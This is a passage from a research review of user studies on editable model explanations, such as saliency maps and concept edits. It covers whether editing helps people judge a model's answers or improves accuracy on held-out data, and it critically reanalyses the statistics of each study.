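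Chen and colleagues then compared three versions of the system with 43 university students. Fifteen could only read the tree, 14 could edit it without help, and 14 used the full CoExplain system. To make the students and the model disagree, the researchers trained the original model on one part of the data and derived the guideline rules from another. In each task, the students guessed the model's prediction for 20 cases, first without the tree and then with it.

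| | Read-only | Editing without help | CoExplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's predictions guessed correctly, with the tree in view: | | | |
| Income | 77.1% | 87.5% | 91.9% |
| House prices | 61.9% | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| Heart disease | 74.4% | 92.8% | 93.9% |
| Final model's accuracy on the original kind of data | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| Final model's accuracy on the guideline's kind of data | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |
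| Edits needed to turn the final tree into the guideline | 13.74 | 3.13 | 6.64 |
| Edits made by the student | – | 14.05 | 9.00 |
| Editing time | – | 7.18 min | 3.36 min |

Both groups that could edit guessed the model's predictions significantly better than the read-only group, and did not differ significantly from each other. The clearest benefit of the suggestions was halving the editing time. Students accepted about 90% of the suggestions.

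The guessing scores need careful interpretation because the groups predicted the behavior of different models. The read-only group had to learn how a model trained by someone else behaved, while the others predicted a model built from rules they had just written. One of these participants said she knew the rule well because she had created it. So the scores show that people understand a model better after rewriting it, but they don't show that editing taught them how the original worked.

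Models that users edited without help were also 19 points less accurate on the original kind of data than the read-only group's models. With CoExplain's suggestions, that gap was about half as large. Both editing groups' models scored higher on the guideline's kind of data, but the effect of the system version across all tasks was not statistically significant.

Several of CoExplain's features could work for maps. A system could show its suggested region next to the user's instead of replacing it. It could separate small changes, such as moving a boundary, from large ones, such as adding a second region. Users could lock a part they were sure about and set how much the system may change the rest. The students who edited rules wanted to keep their main idea and get help with the details, and people who edit maps probably want the same.

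The write mode's exact conversion of a tree into a complete model does not work for explanation maps. A tree covers every case the model will meet, but a map covers only the photograph it was drawn on, so a system has to infer what the user meant for other photographs. Advice about thresholds also depends on outside knowledge, such as the normal range for blood pressure, and no equivalent reference exists for how much weight a model should give a bird's beak.

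Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not extend directly to vision. They suggest first extracting named concepts from the input, then letting people edit rules about those concepts. They tried this on electrocardiograms as a proof of concept, using measurements such as the duration of one part of the heartbeat. For photographs, the concept scores in SALF-CBM could play a similar role.

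### Suggesting where to edit next

When there are many places to edit, a system can save the user from searching through them. Three-dimensional medical scans are an extreme case because the person correcting an outline has to look through many slices to find the errors. *Interactive Medical Image Segmentation with Self-Adaptive Confidence Calibration* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes a system called MECCA that suggests where to look.

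After each round of clicks, MECCA adjusts the probability that each voxel, or three-dimensional pixel, belongs to the organ or tumour. A second network estimates whether each adjustment went in the right direction. MECCA groups similar neighbouring voxels, averages the estimates in each group and marks the five with the lowest confidence. The user then chooses where to click among them.

Oncologists who tried MECCA needed 74 seconds for 45 clicks over five rounds, compared with 116 to 141 seconds for four other systems. Li and colleagues credit most of the saving to MECCA's suggestions, which had almost no effect on accuracy. Adding the suggestions to a basic version of the system raised the Dice score from 86.54% to 86.56% for brain tumours and from 66.43% to 66.56% for livers.

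Later systems use uncertainty to place clicks automatically. In *Evidential Calibrated Uncertainty-Guided Interactive Segmentation paradigm for Ultrasound Images* (2025), one model maps its uncertainty, and the system uses that map to generate points that guide a second model. *U-CFR* (2026) finds the most uncertain pixel on the object's predicted boundary and adds an artificial click there. Automatic clicks make sense when there is a correct outline to find, but for an explanation map they would remove the judgement that the user is there to provide.

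Low confidence may also be the wrong way to choose which regions of a map to point out to users, because a classifier can rely on a shortcut with complete confidence. In the toy bird classifier, the background contributes exactly 3 to the score, with no uncertainty, so a list of the five least certain regions could easily leave it out.

The right suggestions depend on the user's goal. Someone who wants to learn what the model used would benefit from seeing regions whose removal changes the answer, or pairs of regions that can replace each other. Someone looking for shortcuts needs to see regions outside the object that have high attributions. DeepFuse does something similar when it lists the types of object found in highlighted areas. Showing uncertainty is most useful when the map is a rough estimate, as in the early steps of BOREx, because the user can then see which attributions are not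 yet reliable.

### Correcting a misreading

Good suggestions are of limited use if the user misunderstands the explanation. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people without training in machine learning about a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. The participants saw three explanations of one applicant's score:

- *Feature importance*, a chart of how much each fact about the applicant had raised or lowered the score. It presents attributions, as an explanation map does, but for facts instead of pixels.
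- A *counterfactual*, the smallest set of changes that would have led to a better score.
- *Individual conditional expectation* (ICE) curves, which show how the score would change if one fact changed and the others stayed the same.

All nine participants correctly read the information in each explanation. But when an explanation couldn't answer a question, they rarely noticed and made up a plausible rule instead. Four used the importance chart to decide which way a fact should change. One of them reasoned that three features had contributed negatively, so their values must be low and needed to increase. The chart doesn't support this, because it doesn't show how the score would respond to other values. All nine also judged importance from the shape of the ICE curves, which don't show it.

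Someone editing a photograph could easily make the same mistake. A bright patch on a beak means the beak mattered for the answer, but the map doesn't show whether a longer or redder beak would raise the score.

Showing more explanations did not reliably fix the problem. When Xuan and colleagues put all three explanations on one screen, participants tended to stick with their favorite and treat the others as confirmation. A chatbot that answered each question with the right kind of explanation didn't reliably help either, since it never told people why their earlier reading was wrong.

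The researchers therefore built a chatbot that takes four steps:

1. Identify what the user wants to know.
2. Check whether the explanation on the screen can answer it, using a prepared description of that explanation's purpose, workings and limits.
3. If it can't, explain why.
4. Show another explanation that can, and keep the first one in view.

A language model interprets the question and words the reply, but ordinary software computes the explanations, which reduces the risk of invented numbers.

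Xuan and colleagues tested this online with 316 people. Each person saw either feature importance or ICE curves, and had no chatbot, a chatbot that stopped after step 3, or the full chatbot. The chatbot groups practised on two applicants, asking at least five questions about each. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without a chatbot. For six of the ten, the correct answer was "cannot tell from this explanation".

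| Unanswerable questions recognised | Feature importance | ICE curves |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that explains the limit | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot that also shows a suitable explanation | 65.7% | 60.6% |

Chatbot users also did better on the answerable questions, which suggests they hadn't merely learned to choose "cannot tell" more often. For feature importance, accuracy on those questions was 67.6% without a chatbot and 80.4% with the full version. Extra time may partly explain the improvement, since people without a chatbot took about 10 minutes and the others took about 16. It can't explain the difference in accuracy between the two chatbots, because their users took almost equally long.

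Participants understood the explanations much better with the full chatbot, but they did not find them significantly easier to understand. A designer who only asks users whether an explanation is clear could therefore miss most of these errors. Questions that include "cannot tell" as an answer would reveal them.

The study involved no images and no editing, but the same approach could work for a map of one photograph. In many cases, the suitable explanation in step 4 would be an edit:

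| What the user wants to know | Can the map answer it? | What could |
|---|---|---|
| Which patches had the most influence on this answer? | Yes, if it is faithful | The map |
| Would the answer change without the leaves? | Not reliably | Masking the leaves, and masking an equally large irrelevant area for comparison |
| Was it the leaves' colour or their shape? | No | Changing only the colour |
| Does the model rely on leaves in other photographs? | No | Repeating the test on many photographs |
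| Would a correction improve later answers? | No | Retraining the model and testing it on held-out data |

### What users expect their feedback to do

People who can see a model's flaws generally want a way to respond. In *No Explainability without Accountability* (2020), Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues ran two online experiments with 180 people each. Participants reviewed 20 emails that a simple classifier had sorted into "hockey" and "baseball". For half the participants, the interface highlighted the three words that had influenced the classifier most, which is a basic explanation map for text. Participants gave no feedback, corrected or confirmed the label, or listed three words that the classifier should use.

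In the first experiment, the classifier classified about 76.5% of test emails correctly. Highlights made people more frustrated and less trusting, while being able to give feedback had the opposite effect. The worst combination was highlights with no way to give feedback. However, highlights did not increase frustration significantly more for people who couldn't give feedback, as Smith-Renner and colleagues had expected they would. Participants' comments suggest that they were annoyed mainly by the classifier's poor performance, which the highlights made obvious.

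In the second experiment, where the classifier was 94.4% accurate, neither highlights nor feedback significantly affected frustration. But people trusted the classifier less when they had to suggest words without seeing highlights than when they saw no highlights and gave no feedback. Smith-Renner and colleagues conclude that a system should offer explanations and feedback together, at least for simple tasks like this one.

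Seeing the highlights did not make people's feedback more useful. When the researchers later applied everyone's feedback, the suggested words raised the weaker classifier's accuracy to 86.2% on average, compared with 83.6% for corrected labels. Seeing highlights made a difference of less than 0.2 points, but it did affect which words people chose. With the weaker classifier, 28% of the words suggested by people who saw highlights were among the classifier's own top three, compared with 21% for people who didn't. With the better classifier, the figures were 52% and 40%. This looks like mild anchoring, although some of the words that matched the classifier's were no doubt good choices.

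Many participants also misjudged what the classifier would do next. Of the 60 people who gave the weaker classifier no feedback, 53% thought it would now correctly label an email it had previously mislabeled. Some believed that such programs learn from their mistakes simply by running. Among those who did give feedback, 82% expected the correction, but they had been told that the classifier would use their feedback after the 20 emails.

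Smith-Renner and colleagues recommend explaining how a system uses feedback and how accurate it could become. An editable map could have a plain-language label next to the eraser showing whether a stroke makes a display edit, a prediction-time edit or a training edit.

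## Do people judge a model's answers better when they can edit its map?

People can use an editable map to decide whether to trust a model's answer. A user who doubts the label "Summer Tanager" can select other patches, look at the new prediction, and accept or reject the original one. Two small studies tested this with maps whose edits change the model's answer. People did not clearly become better judges in either study.

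### The CHM-Corr++ study

In 2024, Nguyen and colleagues tested CHM-Corr++, which compares the patches a user selects with those of similar training photographs. The 18 participants were mostly master's and doctoral students in machine learning, because the researchers thought the interface was too complex for a first study with other people. Participants saw a photograph of a bird, the predicted species, and five training photographs of that species with the matching patches marked, then accepted or rejected the prediction. With the editable version, they could first select other patches and get a new prediction with new examples. They did this 1.93 times per decision on average.

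The photographs came from a set of 600, half of which the model had misclassified. Someone who accepted every answer would therefore be right about half the time. Participants made 1,400 decisions in batches of 20:

| | Static map | Editable map |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 560 | 840 |
| Judged correctly, all answers | 72.68% | 73.57% |
| Judged correctly, model right | 85.21% | 86.79% |
| Judged correctly, model wrong | 60.13% | 59.39% |

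The overall difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.749). With either version, people accepted about 40% of the wrong answers.

A study of this size could have missed a useful effect. The published averages and standard deviations give a 95% confidence interval from about 5 points worse to 6 points better with the editable map. This interval is too narrow because it treats the 70 batches as independent when they came from only 18 people.

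Participants also saw a higher share of wrong answers than they would in ordinary use, where this classifier is right about 83% of the time. If they accepted correct answers and rejected wrong ones at the same rates there, they would be right on about 81% of photographs with the static map and 82% with the editable one. They would be right slightly more often if they accepted every answer. People would probably reject fewer answers if they knew errors were rare, so these estimates are rough.

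### When a wrong answer survives

Nguyen and colleagues also divided the decisions made with the editable map by what happened to the prediction:

| Original answer | After the user's edits | Judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Stayed the same | 90.80% |
| Right | Changed to a wrong answer | 75.21% |
| Wrong | Stayed the same | 52.55% |
| Wrong | Changed, but never to the right answer | 62.11% |
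| Wrong | Changed to the right answer | 65.43% |

People found an answer more believable if it stayed the same after they edited the map. This helped them when the answer was right, but it also led them to accept more wrong answers. They accepted 47% of the wrong answers that stayed the same, compared with 35 to 38% of those that changed.

Getting the same answer after editing the map is some evidence that the answer is right. If every decision counts equally in these averages, about three quarters of the right answers stayed the same after editing, compared with between 28% and 47% of the wrong ones. So an answer that stayed the same was right perhaps two times in three. That is much weaker evidence than it probably seems to someone who has tried several selections and got "Summer Tanager" every time.

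The evidence is weak because the repeated predictions are not independent. Each one uses the same photograph, the same image features and the same shortlist of 50 training photographs. If only two of those 50 show cardinals, cardinals can get at most two of the 20 votes that decide the answer, whatever the user selects. The model would then answer "Summer Tanager" after almost any edit, because the shortlist contained too few cardinals. An unchanged answer shows that the prediction is stable under the edits the user tried, but it could still be wrong.

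The study scored participants only on whether they judged the model's original answer correctly. Someone who steered the model from "Summer Tanager" to "Cardinal" got no credit for finding the right species, though the change might have persuaded them to reject the original label. The study therefore measured how well people catch errors, not how often a person and an editable model together can name the bird. Editing might do better in a study that scored the final label, but it might also do worse, since some edits turned right answers into wrong ones.

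### Why editing may not have helped

Nguyen and colleagues suggest two explanations. The first is that the automatic patches were already good enough, because most of the birds were well centred and clearly visible. Cluttered scenes, where the model has trouble finding the right pixels, might give users more to correct. This explanation is plausible, and it fits the earlier finding that replacing the automatic patches with a fixed set of body parts slightly lowered the classifier's accuracy.

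The other explanation is that the classifier can't always find the right species, however well the user directs it. This is true of some photographs, but it can't explain much of the problem. Even when an edit did produce the right species, participants rejected the original wrong answer only 65.43% of the time, about 3 percentage points more often than when the edits produced only other wrong species. So even if the classifier could always find the right species after an edit, users might still accept about a third of its mistakes.

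Participants may also have been unable to tell which prediction was right. Nguyen and colleagues recruited them for their knowledge of machine learning, not of birds. A person who can't distinguish a Chipping Sparrow from a Clay-colored Sparrow gains little from seeing the model switch between them. An experienced birdwatcher might recognise the correct name as soon as it appeared, but would also need less help.

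### Active attention

In the 2020 study by Alipour and colleagues, 90 participants predicted whether a network would correctly answer a question about a photograph, before they saw its answer. They were in six groups of 15. A control group saw no explanations, four groups saw different explanations or combinations of them, and one group used active attention, in which the user redraws the network's attention map.

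People in the active-attention group first saw the network's own map, predicted whether its answer would be right, and rated their confidence. After seeing the answer, they drew a new map to try to correct a wrong answer or change a right one. The network then answered again using the new map.

All kinds of explanations helped people predict the network's performance, though the improvement was statistically significant only when the network was wrong. The active-attention group was more confident in its first predictions than the other explanation groups, but less accurate on average. Alipour and colleagues give no significance test for either difference.

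Users made each of these predictions before editing the map for that photograph, so the extra confidence must have come from something else, most likely from editing earlier maps. Steering a network a few times may leave people feeling that they know how it works. The accuracy figures don't support Alipour and colleagues' interpretation that the higher confidence is a sign that interactive explanations build a better mental model of the system.

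Unequal practice also weakens the comparison. Sessions lasted an hour and drawing takes time, so the active-attention group completed only 1,021 trials, compared with 1,826 for the group that saw the same kind of map without editing it. Less practice could explain some of the gap in accuracy, although it makes the active-attention group's higher confidence harder to justify. That group's predictions improved during the session, especially those about the answer the model gave after the user's own drawing. Alipour and colleagues think several rounds of editing per photograph might work better than one.

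### Confidence without accuracy

Confidence can rise without any editing at all. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 27 people visual puzzles in which they had to work out the missing panel of a pattern. Participants answered alone, then again after seeing an AI system's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation, which was either an occlusion heatmap or a rationale written by a language model:

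| | Alone | With the AI's answer | With an explanation too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made people more accurate but no more confident. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation (p = 0.010), which didn't improve their accuracy further. Because the explanation always came last, some of the increase in confidence may come from looking at the same puzzle a third time.

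People's opinions of an explanation can be misleading in the same way. In the study by Alipour and colleagues, people who rated an explanation as more helpful made better predictions when the network was right, but worse ones when it was wrong. An explanation that makes a wrong answer look sensible is likely to feel helpful and so score well in a survey.

Editing can make users falsely confident in a way that static explanations can't, because users can make the model agree with them. In the study by Chen and colleagues, one student who had edited a model's rules in CoExplain said he could trust the AI because its predictions were "in line" with his own. But he had helped write those rules, and the edited models were less accurate than the unedited ones on the original kind of data. Students who could edit became good at predicting the model's answers, which is a different skill from knowing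 whether those answers are right.

### Searching with maps

More encouraging results come from two kinds of task in which people respond to an explanation without redrawing it.

*Explainable, Interactive Content-Based Image Retrieval* (Vasu, Hu and colleagues, 2021) tested maps in an image search. A user started from a picture of, say, a fork and had to find at least 12 other pictures of forks among about 123,000 photographs. The system retrieved similar images, the user marked them as relevant or irrelevant, and a small classifier trained on those marks re-ranked the results. In one version, each result also had an occlusion map showing which regions made it similar to the original picture.

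The maps could improve the user's feedback. If a picture contains a fork but the map shows that the system retrieved it because of the tablecloth, the user might not mark it as a good match.

The study collected 476 sessions from online workers, each of whom searched once with maps and once without, for different objects. For objects that tend to appear in cluttered scenes, people found 18.9 pictures with maps and 17.7 without. After adjusting for the mix of searches, Vasu and colleagues put the gain at 6.5% (p = 0.09). They had set their significance threshold at 0.1, looser than the usual 0.05. The gain was 3.9% and not significant for small objects, and essentially zero for objects in uncluttered scenes.

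The maps also slowed people down. Searches for objects in cluttered scenes took 589 seconds with maps and 441 without, so people found about 1.9 pictures per minute with maps and 2.4 without. They also marked 5.5% more results with maps, nearly matching the 6.5% increase in pictures found. The maps may have made each mark slightly more useful, or people may have found more because they worked for longer. Vasu and colleagues also appear to have sorted the objects into cluttered and uncluttered after seeing the results for each type, which makes the 6.5% increase even less convincing.

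Participants' opinions were inconclusive. Most (83%) agreed that the maps helped them understand how the system "thinks", but 58% agreed that they would rather do the task with maps and 60% agreed that they would rather do it without them.

### Checking a model's reasoning

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, found a larger benefit in a different setting. The team, which included two researchers who had worked on CHM-Corr++, asked 125 undergraduates to check step-by-step solutions to school mathematics problems. Each student saw ten solutions in one of four formats and had to say whether each was correct and, if not, which step was wrong.

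The baseline presented the reasoning as ordinary text. The three interactive formats presented it as highlighted text, lines of simple code, or a graph with arrows from each quantity to the ones computed from it. Students could move through the steps at their own pace but couldn't change them.

| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Wrong step identified |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% |
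| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% |

All three interactive formats did significantly better than plain text on both measures. They did not take significantly longer.

Nine of the ten solutions were wrong by design, so a student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, more than the average in any group. A format that only made students more suspicious would therefore have raised the scores in the first column. The second column is better evidence, because suspicion alone doesn't show a student which step is wrong.

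It is less clear that interactivity caused the improvement, because the new formats also added a summary of the problem, a layout that kept the question in view, and a consistent colour for each quantity. A static graph with the same colours might have worked just as well. Zhou and colleagues also appear to have made a reporting error, since they give the same overall test result, to two decimal places, for accuracy, for finding the wrong step and for response time. The separate comparisons between formats do differ from one another.

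### Editing named concepts

Two newer studies let people correct a named feature, such as "striped chest", which is more specific than a region, and see the answer update. Both used concept bottleneck models, like SALF-CBM.

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) reports one study with 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology. Each diagnosed skin conditions in ten photographs with a model that was right on seven of them. Seven of the 12 used the sliders that changed the model's concepts. Accuracy was 78.6% for participants who made edits and 78.0% for those who didn't.

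When clinicians edited a case, they agreed with the model's first answer 66% of the time, compared with 82% for cases they didn't edit. Furby and colleagues conclude that editing helped clinicians trust the model about as much as they should. But clinicians chose which cases to edit, and people are more likely to use the sliders when they already doubt the answer, so the lower agreement may have come before the edits.

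In the second study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played Blackjack with advice from a model. Of the 52 who could edit its concepts, 23 did. They agreed with the model more often on moves for which they had made edits, 86.7% compared with 77.1%. But this measure counted a match with either the original advice or the advice after an edit, so editing gave them more chances to match. Agreement with the original advice alone was nearly the same, at 76.7% and 77.1%. Editing did not significantly improve how well people played.

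Furby and colleagues also found that people often made the concepts more accurate without improving the model's answer. A model may not weigh concepts as a person would, so correcting one doesn't guarantee a better answer. The exception was a Blackjack model that the researchers had deliberately made worse at reading certain cards. Human corrections raised or at least preserved that model's accuracy.

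The largest study is more recent. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, assigned 705 people at random to four levels of support. In one experiment, 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, with the help of concepts such as "time pressure". In the other, 342 people distinguished two species of sparrow, using features such as "white throat". Each person judged ten items, and the model was right on eight of them:

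| Support | Accuracy, emails | Accuracy, sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and fixed concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

Being able to edit the concepts added at most one point. Bogani and colleagues still see promise in editing, because about a third of the people who could edit never did. In the sparrow task, people who did edit were 86% accurate, significantly higher than the 79% for people who saw only the model's answer. They also resisted the model's mistakes somewhat better. In the email task, leaving out the people who never edited made no difference.

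The 86% is hard to interpret because it leaves out the people who chose not to edit, so the groups may no longer be comparable despite random assignment. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge that the editors may have been more motivated, but doubt that this explains the whole gain, since the same selection brought no gain for emails. However, if the 56 editors scored 86% and all 86 people who could edit scored 83%, the 30 who didn't edit must have scored about 77%. Those 30 saw the same concepts as the people who couldn't edit, who scored 82%. Dividing the group by editing therefore seems to have partly separated more careful participants from less careful ones.

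People who could edit the concepts were more confident and more accurate about the sparrows than people with no help. But in both tasks, they were less likely than people who saw only the model's answer to say the system could outperform a novice, probably because they had noticed its mistakes. Bogani and colleagues found that people changed a sparrow concept 33% of the time when the model had it wrong and 5% when the model had it right.

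### What separates the successes from the failures

The results depend partly on what each study compared. Vasu and colleagues compared maps with no maps, and Zhou and colleagues compared redesigned displays with plain text. The CHM-Corr++ study compared an editable explanation with a static version of the same one, which is a harder test. Bogani and colleagues made both kinds of comparison in one experiment and found that nearly all of the improvement came from the explanation and the model's answer, with very little from editing. The positive results are therefore weak evidence that editing itself helps people judge answers.

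Another difference is whether users can check the explanation themselves. A student can redo the arithmetic in step 4, and someone who knows nothing about sparrows can still see whether a bird's chest has stripes. Users will find it much harder to judge whether a classifier should compare the patch above the left wing. Seeing a new prediction based on that patch doesn't help much either, unless they already know the species.

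Cohen and colleagues' other experiments fit this account. With 100 people and more of the visual puzzles, neither heatmaps nor written rationales improved accuracy significantly over the AI's answer alone. On logic questions from a law school admission test, with 80 people, rationales written by a language model raised accuracy from 48.5% to 72.5%. A reader can check a written argument against the wording of the question, but a heatmap contains no argument. Still, being checkable in principle was not enough, because explanations written by experts did not produce the same gain.

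Editing also has to be worth the user's effort. In the image search, better feedback led directly to better results, but participants in the bird study gained nothing by correcting a label. Users may also ignore the controls, as a third of Bogani and colleagues' participants did. Panigrahi and colleagues heard that interactive controls were sometimes confusing or inconvenient.

These results are another reason to prefer named segments to grid cells in an editable map. They also suggest showing a warning beside any answer that stays the same after an edit, that the model may be repeating the same mistake. Neither idea has been tested directly yet. A good test would randomly assign people to a static or an editable version of the same map, use cluttered photographs, and score both users' verdicts on the original answer and their final labels. It would also measure users' confidence, to detect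 any increase that their accuracy doesn't justify.

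## Does correcting the map make the model more accurate on new data?

A training edit should improve the model's answers to inputs that nobody has edited, so only held-out data can show whether it worked. A model can easily improve on the examples a user corrected while staying the same or getting worse on everything else.

Wu, Weld and Heer (2019), in *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, measured this by letting people remove words from a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. Removing a word is less precise than redrawing a map, because the classifier then ignores that word in every review. But the user's task is much the same, since they look at one piece of evidence at a time and decide whether the model should use it.

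### Fixing what is on the screen

In the first experiment, 100 crowdworkers each judged whether 56 words, such as "awful" and "life", were relevant to a review's sentiment. For each word, they saw ten snippets containing it and two scores that supposedly showed how well a model would do with and without it. Wu and colleagues had made up the scores so that they sometimes contradicted common sense. People relied mainly on what they already knew. With both factors on the same scale, a word's emotional strength affected their decisions about three times as much as the scores did.

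The second experiment used a real model and 25 people who had taken a machine-learning course or built models. For each person, the system trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on 400 reviews. For each of 56 informative words, it trained one model with the word and one without, and showed the participant both F1 scores on a development set of another 100 reviews. The participant kept or removed the word, and the next comparison started from the updated model. The system used another 2,500 reviews only for the final test.

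| Reviews | F1 before editing | F1 after editing |
|---|---|---|
| Development set (100, used for feedback) | 0.767 | 0.807 |
| Test set (2,500, not used for feedback) | 0.774 | 0.763 |

The participants saw their models improve by four points, but the edits didn't help on new reviews, where performance fell by about one point. Wu and colleagues report that the fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.230). That is hard to reconcile with the mean and standard deviation they give for the change (−0.011 and 0.019), which for 25 people would put the 95% confidence interval at about −0.019 to −0.003, entirely below zero.

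For example, suppose ten words have no predictive value, and removing any one of them flips the model's answer on two of the 100 development reviews. Each flip is equally likely to be a correction or a new mistake, so a quarter of the removals will correct both reviews. Someone who removes a word only when that raises the development score will remove two or three of the ten, gaining about five correct answers on the development set but none on new reviews.

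The real feedback was at least this noisy. Removing one word, out of about 6,460 words and phrases, changed the F1 score on the development set by 0.04 to 0.05 on average, as much as all 56 decisions achieved together. Most of that change was probably chance, because a hundred reviews is a small sample and a random forest comes out slightly different each time it is trained.

Participants didn't always follow the score. They removed about 28 words each, and the score favoured removal for only half of those. On average, they rated the score's importance to them at 1.96 out of 5. It seems that even a slight preference for changes that look good can add up over dozens of decisions.

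Wu and colleagues then simulated users in 97,200 runs with different data, learning algorithms and ways of choosing edits. Some simulated users followed the score, some followed the emotional strength of the word, and some mixed the two as the practitioners had. On average, none of these approaches improved performance on the test data. In one strategy, the simulated user took the document with the worst error and changed its features until the label was right, much like correcting the map of a single misclassified photograph. This strategy had no significant effect either.

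The amount of data did matter. Edits helped slightly with 500 labelled texts, made no significant difference with 1,000, and did slight harm with 5,000. The result for 500 texts doesn't fit with that of the practitioners' models, which had exactly that much data (400 reviews for training and 100 for development) but did not improve. All of these effects were small compared with the benefit of having more labelled texts.

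Wu and colleagues say that their results concern one kind of edit to one kind of classifier. Their participants saw no explanation of how the model worked, and the system applied every decision exactly as given. A system for editing maps could differ in both respects.

### Advice when data are scarce

Two other studies found that advice about words did help, in both cases when the model had very few labelled examples.

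In a study from 2005, Raghavan, Madani and Jones, in *InterActive Feature Selection*, asked eight people which words would help to sort documents by topic. Judging a word took them about 3 seconds, compared with 14 for labelling a whole document. They picked out 65% of the 20 most useful words, while a classifier trained on 50 labelled documents found 38%. The researchers then replayed these judgements in a simulation in which the classifier multiplied the value of each chosen word by ten. These are the F1 scores:

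| Topic | 7 labelled documents | The same, with advice | 22 labelled documents | The same, with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball or hockey | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Company earnings | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Cars or motorcycles | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Hurricane Mitch | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.58 |
| Middle East politics | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.49 |

For four of the five topics, the benefit was smaller with 22 documents than with 7. For cars and motorcycles it almost disappeared.

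These figures probably overstate how useful the advice is. People judged a list that mixed the 20 best words with much less useful ones, and Raghavan and colleagues had used the labels of the entire collection to find the best ones. The list therefore contained information the classifier didn't have.

Das, Moore and colleagues avoided this problem in *End-User Feature Labeling* (2013). They gave 43 people with no background in machine learning 24 labelled messages from four online newsgroups, and let them highlight any text that seemed typical of its group. In up to twelve minutes, participants marked about eight features per group. All three main algorithms in the study were significantly more accurate with this advice than without it. The gains were up to 10 F1 points smaller than with ideal advice, which a program had worked out from the labels. Tests with simulated users can therefore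 be much too optimistic, and many map-correction experiments simulate their corrections.

The participants in these two studies never saw a performance score, so they could not tune the model to a small development set. They could contribute only what they knew about hockey or medicine, much as a birdwatcher might mark a cardinal's beak from general knowledge. A birdwatcher who keeps redrawing the map until an on-screen score goes up is more like Wu and colleagues' practitioners.

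### Counting the same evidence twice

Hiding the score only partly solves the problem, because an explanation also carries information about the training data. If the user adopts part of the model's map and sends it back, the model receives some of its own output as if it were independent evidence.

*User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction* (Daee, Peltola and colleagues, 2017) presents a way to subtract from users' feedback the part that came from what they had been shown. The model predicted star ratings for kitchen products from 824 words and phrases in their reviews, with only 500 reviews for training. Participants used sliders to set the probability that each of 70 of these keywords was relevant to the rating. The sliders all started at zero in one version and at the model's estimates in the other.

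If the model showed a probability $m$ and the user answered $u$, the correction assumes that the user combined the model's estimate with their own knowledge according to Bayes' theorem. The strength of that knowledge is then

$$\frac{A}{B} = \frac{u/(1-u)}{m/(1-m)}$$

where $A$ and $B$ are how likely the user's private knowledge would be if the keyword were relevant and if it were irrelevant. Suppose the model shows 0.8, which is odds of 4 to 1, and the user moves the slider to 0.9, or 9 to 1. The user has added only a factor of 9/4 = 2.25. A system that treats the 0.9 as separate evidence multiplies 4 by 9, gets odds of 36 to 1 and becomes 97% certain. With the correction, it multiplies 4 by 2.25 and arrives at 0.9, which is what the user said.

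Of the 48 people who took part, the analysis kept 45. These are the average squared errors on 4,649 new reviews:

| Sliders started at | No advice | Advice taken at face value | Advice after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero (23 people) | 1.835 | 1.749 | – |
| The model's estimate (22 people) | 1.835 | 1.744 | 1.705 |

Taking the advice at face value cut the error by about 5%, and the correction brought the total reduction to 7%. The correction improved the result for all 22 participants. Their answers also correlated more strongly with the model's estimates than those of people who started from zero (0.46 compared with 0.33), so the starting position influenced them somewhat, even though 10 of the 22 said they had not considered the estimates much.

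No real user follows Bayes' theorem exactly, and Daee and colleagues tested only one round of advice. A map-editing system could still use the same idea, since it has a record of the starting region it showed. It could give little weight to patches the user left unchanged and more to those the user added or erased.

### Human maps, inverted maps and random maps

If a model becomes more accurate on held-out data after training on corrected maps, the maps may have taught it where to look. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) tested this explanation in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* by training on maps that were deliberately wrong.

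Researchers have tested this on visual question answering (VQA), in which a model answers questions about photographs. These models often guess from the question alone. If most bananas in the training data are yellow, a model can answer "What colour is the banana?" without using the picture. The VQA-CP test exposes this guessing by changing how common each answer is between the training and test data, so the usual guess is often wrong.

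Two methods that add an explanation loss to training had produced large gains on this test. HINT penalises the model if its gradients rank the regions of a picture differently from a person's map. SCR uses people's written explanations to infer which regions are important. It penalises the model if an unimportant region affects the right answer more than an important one, or if the region that matters most for the right answer affects wrong answers even more.

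Shrestha and colleagues repeated the training with three kinds of bad map. An inverted map replaces each human importance score $s$ with $1 - s$, which trains the model to focus on the regions people scored as least important. A fixed random map assigns each region a random score and keeps it throughout training. A changing random map gets new random scores on every pass through the training data.

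| Training | Accuracy on training data | Accuracy on VQA-CP test | Accuracy on VQAv2, where common answers stay common |
|---|---|---|---|
| No maps | 84.0% | 40.1% | 64.4% |
| HINT, human maps | 73.9% | 48.2% | 61.3% |
| HINT, inverted maps | 71.2% | 48.0% | 60.3% |
| HINT, changing random maps | 71.9% | 48.1% | 59.4% |
| SCR, human explanations | 75.9% | 49.1% | 61.3% |
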